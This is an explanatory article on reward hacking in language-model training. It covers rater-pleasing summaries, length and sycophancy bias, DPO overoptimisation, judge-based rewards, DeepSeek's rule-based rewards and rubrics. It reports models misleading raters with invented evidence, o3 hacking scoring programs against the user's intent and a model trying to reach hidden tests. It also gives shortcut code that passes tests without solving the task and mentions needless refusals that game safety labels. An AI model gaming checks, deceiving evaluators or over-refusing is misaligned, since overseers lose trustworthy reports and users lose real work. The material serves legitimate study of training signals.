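A model can still hack a signal built from comparisons. Comparisons cancel whatever affects both texts equally, such as a rater's strictness or the difficulty of the prompt. But anything that differs between the texts and sways the rater gets into the data, and training can exploit it. Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent this, and neither does rewarding a text for the comparisons it wins. Collecting new comparisons during training helps more, but only with faults that raters notice.

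### Summaries that copy

An early OpenAI project shows how raters' shortcuts can shape a model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 (774 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers from an outside company picked the best of four summaries of each text. The researchers fitted a reward model to 60,000 labels for each kind of text, using a four-option version of the Bradley–Terry model, and trained GPT-2 on its scores with a KL penalty.

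The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied | 71% | 98% |
| Labellers preferred the model's summary to the human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers preferred it to the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 that the researchers checked | 26 | 29 |

Another version learned to imitate human summaries before training on comparisons. It copied only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. Labellers preferred the copying model to this one in 80% of cases on Reddit and 74% on news.

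Copying is an easy way to make a summary accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but none about copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally before the training, and those summaries were accurate, so the reward reinforced copying. The model also copied selectively. It reused the first three words of 28.3% of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "so".

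Accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers liked copied text so much more than human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since spotting a copied sentence takes much less time than checking a paraphrase, but they did not observe labellers doing this. The preference may have been partly reasonable for news, where Stiennon's later project found faults in the human summaries. It is harder to defend for Reddit, where labellers chose the first three sentences of a post over the poster's own summary 97% of the time.

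The researchers wanted good summaries, and they concluded that the labellers were judging something else. By that standard the model hacked its reward, though it did not if the true reward is whatever these labellers choose. The win rates could not have revealed the problem, because the same pool of labellers supplied the training data and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues call that kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

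### Features that go with winning

A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that merely tends to accompany the better answer, such as length. Suppose the longer of two answers wins 60% of comparisons and is typically 50 words longer. A reward model that learned only this would add log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to an answer's score for every 50 words. An answer 500 words longer than its rival would then score 4.1 higher, a predicted win rate of 98%. No rater has compared two such answers, and most would probably choose the shorter one.

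*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier cases of this kind. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one, Singhal and colleagues found that a reward learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange led to longer but worse answers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, and that people sometimes approve flawed answers because the answers are sycophantic.

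Comparisons can still reward agreement with the user because agreement, like length, can differ between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a user wrongly says that a historical figure died in 1810 and asks for a short biography. One answer repeats the date and the other corrects it. Comparing them cancels the effect of the prompt, which they share, but not the effect of agreement. If raters share the mistake or dislike being corrected, they will choose the answer that repeats the wrong date.

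Recent commercial systems need deliberate work to control such features. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta fitted 70-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward models to their choices. To keep the reward models from relying on superficial features, Meta filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count. It also tracked how often particular features, such as the phrase "I feel like", appeared in chosen and rejected replies.

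The reward model still favoured English replies to users who wrote in Hindi, and the chatbot often answered them in English. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model, along with other training examples from failures in real conversations. On a difficult test set, the rate of wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5%. The chatbot also overused phrases such as "OMG" (4.14% of replies) and "mind blown" (3.2%). Nie and colleagues attribute the repetition partly to the chatbot's tendency to imitate phrases in its prompts, rather than to the reward alone.

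Filtering pairs can remove only the features that somebody thought to measure, and it can also leave gaps in the data. If every remaining pair has replies of similar length, the data contain no evidence about very long replies, so their rewards depend on how the network happens to generalise. The two-token summaries in the experiments by Pang's group came from a similar gap.

### When raters can't tell which answer is right

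Careful, unbiased raters can also be wrong, because some answers are too hard to check in the time available. Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes this worse. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program.

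The raters were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 engineering and computer science students. They judged outputs from before and after reward training for 250 questions in each task, without knowing which model had produced them. Because both tasks had known correct answers, the researchers could measure the raters' mistakes.

Only one of the three rewards came from comparisons. It was a reward model fitted to data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two chatbots and pick the better one. The second reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and the arguments given for them. For programs, the reward was whether the output passed the two easiest tests, a stand-in for the few simple tests people usually write.

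| Reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. Wen and colleagues report that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending wrong answers to questions. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, against 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than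 on the untrained model's, so carelessness does not explain the rise in their errors.

These figures are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But the table can no longer be used to show that ordinary training makes models mislead people, or by how much.

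This criticism applies less to the error rates from before the reward training. On the question task, raters were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choices from raters this inaccurate carry little information about which answer is correct, so a feature that sways the raters can easily influence the reward more than correctness does.

Suppose raters choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 58% of the time when both are equally persuasive, and a persuasive answer over a clumsy one 70% of the time when both are equally correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is 0.32 higher for the correct answer in the first case and 0.85 higher for the persuasive answer in the second. If the two effects are additive, a persuasive incorrect answer scores 0.52 higher than a clumsy correct one. When a model finds it easier to write persuasively than to work out the correct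 answer, training will mainly make it more persuasive.

The raters in this study judged one output at a time. Seeing a right answer next to a wrong one might help them notice faults. Wen and colleagues leave open whether raters would be harder to mislead if they gave another form of feedback.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, so there is no separate reward model whose mistakes a model could exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this prevents overoptimisation. They compared it with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods start from z, the quantity inside σ in the loss for direct preference optimisation, which measures how much training has favoured the preferred text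 over the rejected one. They differ in the loss they apply to it:

| Method | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | −log σ(z) | A larger gap always lowers the loss |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | The loss is lowest at a gap of 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | The loss stops falling once the gap reaches 1 |

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Policies trained with a β small enough to let them move far usually performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

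The smallest models reached high KL divergences, and their win rates began to decline almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant method and showed little or no decline with the largest model. Its loss has a stopping point, but that alone doesn't explain this, because SLiC's loss has one too and SLiC performed about as well as direct preference optimisation. The curve that Gao's group fitted to explicit reward models also fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well.

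The small models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicts its implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and a better predictor when a strong penalty kept the policy close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, learns the simplest features first.

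Correcting for length raised length-adjusted win rates, but quality still rose and then fell, so length was not the only feature that training exploited. The correction may even have made the decline worse, and at low KL divergences the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one.

Developers also can't rely on the usual training statistics to find the best stopping point. Within each model size, how often the implicit reward picked out the preferred text showed no clear relationship with the win rate, and the loss did not track it either.

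These methods can fail because they still fit a reward to a limited set of comparisons, even though the reward is now part of the language model. The loss measures only the difference between two texts that people have judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, each with a probability of one third under the reference model. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C.

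| Policy | A | B | C | Average loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Only the judged answers | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Almost only the unjudged answer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.69 | 1.04 |

All three policies have the lowest possible loss on these data, so nothing in the comparisons steers training away from the last one, whether C is excellent or nonsense. The KL penalty doesn't help, because it appears only in the derivation of the method, and the loss is calculated without the probability of C.

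Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison in an artificial task that resembles choosing tokens. With all three methods, the trained network gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while the probability of the sequences in the comparison fell. With real language models, the probability of the preferred texts fell as summaries first improved and later got worse, so such a fall isn't a reliable sign of failure.

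This is good evidence that removing the reward model doesn't eliminate overoptimisation. It doesn't show how common the problem is in large modern systems, because the biggest model tested had only 6.9 billion parameters. The experiments also used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward, and GPT-4 has its own biases.

### Rewarding the number of wins

Another approach keeps a judge that compares two answers, and uses its verdicts directly as rewards. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, so the developer must convert wins and losses into scores. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for this. The judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning before naming the better answer.

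In the simplest version, the model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge compares them with each other as in a tournament. Each answer's reward is its number of wins, multiplied by a constant. Training then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. With four answers and no contradictions, the results look like this:

| Answer | Wins | Reward after adjustment |
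|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 1.34 |
| Second | 2 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0 | −1.34 |

The judge's verdicts can be inconsistent, so the method has it compare each pair several times. Suppose that in eight votes per pair, A beats B by 8 to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. These results form a cycle. The method uses the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that overrides the fewest votes. The ranking A, B, C overrides 6 of the 24 votes, fewer than any other order. For larger groups, the method uses a faster approximation.

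A second version compares each new answer with a fixed set of answers, which Wang and colleagues call anchors, from a reference model. This saves comparisons only when there are few anchors relative to the number of new answers. Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to save comparisons, but their main experiments used eight new answers and eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons per prompt. Comparing the eight new answers with each other takes at most 28.

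The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several rewards, all learned from the same 40,500 human preferences. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of an older version of GPT-4. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge and MATH-500 tests mathematics, both using questions with known answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
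|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 27.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model | 33.2 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability of preferring the answer | 35.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, with eight votes | 41.3 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same kind of judge and differ in how its verdicts become rewards. Unlike the judge, the ordinary reward model did not learn from the raters' written explanations. Counting wins improved all three results. The gain in mathematics matters most, since pleasing a judge's taste would not make more answers correct. With the two older rewards, the AlpacaEval score rose while the knowledge score fell, so a model can gain a judge's approval while getting worse at something else.

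The results still don't show that counting wins prevents hacking. The researchers saved the model every 100 steps and reported the version that did best on a validation set, so any later decline would not appear in the table. Their theoretical argument for anchors concerns stability. If each new answer competes against other new answers, its reward can fall because the others have improved, whereas fixed anchors keep the standard constant. But a constant standard can still be wrong, as when a judge always chooses the more confident answer and so consistently rewards confidence.

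Any comparison, including counting wins, can magnify a judge's slight preference for a confident tone, and repeated votes magnify it further. A judge that chooses the confident answer 60% of the time on a single vote will choose it 73% of the time by a majority of nine independent votes.

A tournament among new answers also makes hacking harder to detect. Four answers compared in pairs always share six wins, so the average is 1.5 wins whether the answers are all excellent or all terrible. The average reward therefore can't rise during training, so a developer can't watch for rising reward and falling quality. Anchors avoid this problem because the win rate against them can rise, but they stop providing a signal once every new answer beats every anchor.

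### Collecting new comparisons

To best respond to all these failures, developers can keep collecting comparisons of the model's latest outputs and refit the reward to them.

Ziegler and colleagues tested this by collecting labels throughout training and refitting the reward model 19 times. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the same number of labels, all for texts from the original GPT-2. Labellers preferred the summaries from repeated collection in 64% of cases for Reddit (the paper also gives 71%) and 65% for news. When the task was only to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, repeated collection made no difference, and 5,000 labels were enough. The researchers repeated their experiments only a few times and warn that results varied considerably between runs.

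Meta's project provides newer evidence on a much larger scale. Nie and colleagues refitted their reward model as each new batch of comparisons arrived. The table shows how often each version picked the reply that annotators chose, in conversations where they judged only the last reply.

| Reward model fitted to data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
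| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model predicted later batches only slightly better than guessing. Once its training data included a batch, its accuracy on that batch rose above 70%, with little loss on older ones. A reward model that is never retrained can therefore go out of date within weeks. Some of the change between batches may have come from users and their topics, as well as from the chatbot's replies.

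Meta also tested new versions of the chatbot on randomly chosen users for seven days each. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, is a clear case of overoptimisation. The reward model preferred its replies to users over the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and the share of people who used the chatbot hardly changed. Version 12's win rate under the reward model had fallen to 43.7% on conversations from internal testing, which could have served as a warning.

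Version 12 also used far more emojis. For the next versions, Meta changed the annotators' instructions and the mix of data, and emoji use fell. Meta also began to treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting. Engagement then rose again. Meta made these changes together, so the separate effect of the new comparisons is unknown.

This shows that repeated collection can be part of a successful process, at least by Meta's standard of engagement. But a chatbot can keep people talking without giving them better answers. Meta's live tests also provided an independent measurement. Without it, the reward model's high win rate would have made version 12 look like one of the best.

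New comparisons can correct a fault only if raters recognise it and the pairs let them choose against it. In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, copying persisted through every refit because labellers kept choosing copied sentences. Repeated collection also made the problem harder to find. Labels went into training as they arrived, so by the time the team identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The researchers recommended collecting labels in separate batches and checking each batch before the next round of training.

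More data doesn't help when the raters' mistake is consistent. Suppose they choose a fluent but wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the estimated reward is about 0.41 higher for the wrong answer, with a margin of error of 0.40. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to 0.04, but the wrong answer still has the higher estimated reward.

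## When is a hand-written rule still the better reward?

More comparisons can't correct a mistake that raters share, but some tasks don't need raters. If a problem has a definite answer, a developer can write a program that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. It is a hand-written rule, like BLEU and ROUGE, but it checks whether the result is right, while they measure how closely the wording matches a reference.

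*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, traces the recent popularity of hand-written rules to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives the usual explanation that readers' preferences are subjective, while a program can verify answers in mathematics and code.

### Rules for reasoning

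DeepSeek used rule-based rewards wherever it could when training DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls this approach "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text.

The reward had two equally weighted parts. For accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer with the known answer or ran its code against tests. For format, another program checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Training compared the rewards of 16 attempts at each problem. After 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

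DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models here because it had seen models hack them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. Meta's reward models went out of date within weeks, which supports the second reason. A rule that compares two numbers stays just as accurate however much the model's writing changes.

The rules also limited what the model could practise. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles in the reasoning data. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

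A model's accuracy can improve even if it didn't learn from the rule. *Sailing by the Stars* cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work like correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. Choshen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a translation system with a constant reward. A second run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on the rule.

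### Learned rewards for everything else

R1-Zero was good at reasoning, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weaker at writing and general questions. DeepSeek added example answers and more rewards to the training to produce the final model, DeepSeek-R1.

One of the new rewards was another rule, the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language. DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model. Without the rule, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

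For open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure that the preferred and rejected answers were similar in length overall.

The company used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In an example in the supplement, the helpfulness reward rises while performance on programming problems falls. This is weaker evidence of hacking than it seems, because the reward model was trained only on questions that didn't involve reasoning. The example shows that training on this reward harmed coding, but not that the answers it scored became less helpful.

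DeepSeek-R1 went through two stages of reinforcement learning, and its scores before and after each stage show what the different rewards contributed. The table gives AIME scores for mathematics and AlpacaEval 2 scores for open-ended answers.

| Rewards used in the stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 59.0 → 74.0 | 50.1 → 55.8 |
| Rules and reward models | 78.1 → 79.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |

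Between the two stages, DeepSeek trained the model on about 800,000 example answers, so the starting scores in the second row differ from the final scores in the first. The rules mainly improved mathematics, and most of the improvement in open-ended answers came in the stage that added reward models. But AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, and DeepSeek trained its reward model on choices also made by a language model. Some of the 25-point gain may therefore come from answers that language models rate more highly but people don't.

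### What makes a check strong

A strong check rewards the result the designer wants. For a calculation, checking the final answer does this, but checking the format does not, because a wrong answer can be formatted correctly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, warns that format rewards may encourage reward hacking. It also cites a finding that models can learn the format from accuracy rewards alone if the prompt is well designed.

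A format reward probably does limited damage when training compares attempts at the same problem. Once all 16 attempts have the right format, each gets the same bonus. The program then subtracts their average reward, which cancels the bonus and leaves only differences in accuracy.

A check should also be hard to pass by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options, so a guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. With four options, a model that guesses on all 16 attempts will be right about four times, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses. Over many questions, most of this noise should cancel out. But if the longest option is correct more often than chance, a model can earn extra reward by choosing it, without learning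 any science.

Finally, the check has to cover the whole task. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-competition websites that don't publish their tests, so it had to make its own. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated possible tests. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then chose sets of tests that caught known incorrect solutions. Choosing tests by the errors they detect is a good way to build a check, but the incorrect solutions came from earlier submissions, so a model may still make a new kind of mistake that passes.

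### Passing the tests without solving the task

Even a strong check is a proxy for what the designer wants. Suppose the task is to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and the reward is 1 if the function passes these tests:

```python
assert is_leap(2020) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2024) == True
```

All three of the following functions earn the full reward:

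```python
def is_leap(year):    # correct
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def is_leap(year):    # ignores the rule for centuries
    return year % 4 == 0

def is_leap(year):    # works only for the tested years
    return year in (2020, 2024)
```

For the 201 years from 1900 to 2100, the correct function makes no mistakes. The one that ignores centuries is wrong only for 1900 and 2100, and the one that lists the tested years is wrong for 47 years. If every correct program passes the tests, we can define the gap between passing and solving as

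$$\text{gap}=P(\text{passes the tests})-P(\text{solves the task})$$

Suppose that before training, a model writes the correct function 40% of the time, a function without the century rule 20% of the time, and a list of the tested years 1% of the time. Its other programs fail the tests. The model passes the tests 61% of the time but solves the task 40% of the time, a gap of 21 percentage points.

The formula for the optimal policy in the first section multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, because they all have the same reward. With a very weak KL penalty, the model always passes, and the three functions have probabilities of 66%, 33% and 2%. The gap has grown to 34 points, but the model also solves the task more often than before. The padded summary in the first section did more harm because it had a higher reward than the accurate one. A pass-or-fail check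 never ranks a wrong program above a right one, as long as every right one passes.

The risk is greater on hard problems. If the model writes a correct program 0.1% of the time and a passing shortcut 1% of the time, the same calculation gives 9% correct programs and 91% shortcuts. Real training can be worse because one network learns from all the problems. Shortcuts learned on hard problems may spread to easier ones that the model used to solve properly. The true reward would then fall while the pass rate stayed high.

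Adding a test for 1900 would catch the missing century rule, and a test for 2016 would catch the list, but neither would check whether the code is readable. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of checks on final answers. Such checks ignore the steps that led to the answer, so a valid argument and an invented one can get the same score. They argue that this encourages models to guess and make up reasoning afterwards.

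### Gaming the tests

Coding agents can run programs and edit files, so they can sometimes tamper with the check itself as well as pass it undeservedly.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 did so in about 30% of runs, including every run of one task.

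METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program there. The tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. The true rates may be higher, because METR's detection methods missed some known cases.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all reward hacking. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

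o3 did not learn from METR's scores, so they were not rewards. METR believes the model picked up the habit in earlier training, where similar behaviour probably earned reward.

METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor detects a hack also rewards hacks that the monitor misses, and recommends repairing the scoring program instead. A hand-written rule is easier to repair than a reward model. Once developers notice a hack, they can read the rule, find the fault and add a test, whereas a reward model has no single line to correct.

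Hacking can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up, and sometimes tried to get at hidden tests and answers. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

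| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. If these tasks had been part of training, every successful cheat that went unnoticed would have earned the same reward as honest work.

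METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training may work best where a program can check the result, which would explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the tasks.

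### Effects beyond the tests

Learning to cheat on tests may affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack coding tasks in the company's own training environments later behaved badly in unrelated evaluations.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this by giving four open models programming problems with deliberately weak checks. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses but told the model not to use them, and all four models still learned to hack under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the weaknesses from roughly 70,000 artificial documents, and only two of the four learned to hack.

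The wider effects were inconsistent. The researchers averaged the rate of bad behaviour over six evaluations. In the version with documents, one model averaged 12.8%, mostly because its rate was 65% in a single evaluation. The models that hacked in the other runs of this version averaged between 5.7% and 10.0%. The documents had made two of the four models behave worse before any reward training, so hacking was not the only possible cause. The experiment gives Anthropic's warning some support, but it doesn't show that every model that learns to game a test will become harmful in other ways.

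### Rubrics as a middle case

A rubric is a list of written criteria that a judge, usually another language model, applies to each answer. The developer chooses the criteria and how many points each is worth, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to explain refunds, and scores each answer with a rubric. The rubric gives 2 points for stating the 30-day deadline, 2 for listing the required documents and 1 for a clear and polite tone. The deadline criterion is almost a verifiable reward, because a program could check it, while the tone score depends on the judge. An answer that gives the deadline as both 30 days and 14 days may still earn the 2 points, unless the rubric also penalises contradictions. Adding criteria closes gaps like this one, but listing every fault in advance is hard, as it is with hand-written formulas.

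DeepSeek used written criteria in two ways. For some problems where a rule could not check the answer, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer and asked whether the new answer was correct. It used those verdicts to select examples for the model to imitate. For open-ended requests, it told the judge to write its own answer first, then compare the two candidates for helpfulness, relevance and concision. Checking an answer against a reference requires much less interpretation than deciding whether it is "helpful".

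Rubrics probably make a judge harder to distract. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, scores for following specific formatting instructions remained reliable when a bad answer became more assertive. But they did not train a model against the judge, so their result doesn't show how long the advantage would last under optimisation. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings where a model can learn to exploit the judge, though the listing doesn't show how often this happens. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that rewards from a model become easier to exploit as training continues, and this includes rubric scores when the judge is a model.

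It makes sense to check as many criteria as possible with a program and leave the rest to a judge. People should also read the highest-scoring answers, because answers that meet a criterion's wording but not its purpose tend to appear there.

### Choosing a signal for the task

Some decisions need an absolute limit, which comparisons alone can't set. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers individually labeled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines.

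A limit, such as a ban on unsafe answers, should also be applied before answers are compared for helpfulness. If it is only a penalty in a sum, a high helpfulness score can outweigh it. Suppose an unsafe answer scores 4 for helpfulness and loses 1 point for safety, while a safe answer scores 2 and loses nothing. The unsafe answer then wins by 3 to 2.

A model can game safety labels too, because an empty refusal is safe. DeepSeek gave each general request either the helpfulness reward or the safety reward, so on requests with only the safety reward, an empty refusal could score as well as a careful and useful answer. Labeling needless refusals would help correct this.

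| Kind of task | Suitable signal | Reason | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with one checkable answer | Match with the known answer | The rule stays accurate as the model's writing changes | Lucky guesses and invented reasoning earn full reward |
| Code with a clear specification | Hidden tests that the model can't alter | Running the code tests what it does, whatever its style | The code passes the tests without solving the task, or the model tampers with them |
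| Answer with several written requirements | Rubric, with programs checking what they can | Separate criteria make the standard explicit | The answer meets the wording of a criterion but not its purpose, or misleads the judge |
| Open-ended writing or advice | Preference comparisons, with limited training and fresh data | People can recognise quality that they can't define in a rule | Length, confidence or agreement with the user wins over substance |
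| Decision with an absolute threshold, such as a safety limit | Labels for single answers, applied as a limit | A comparison can name a winner when both answers are unacceptable | Unfamiliar harmful answers pass, or the model refuses harmless requests |
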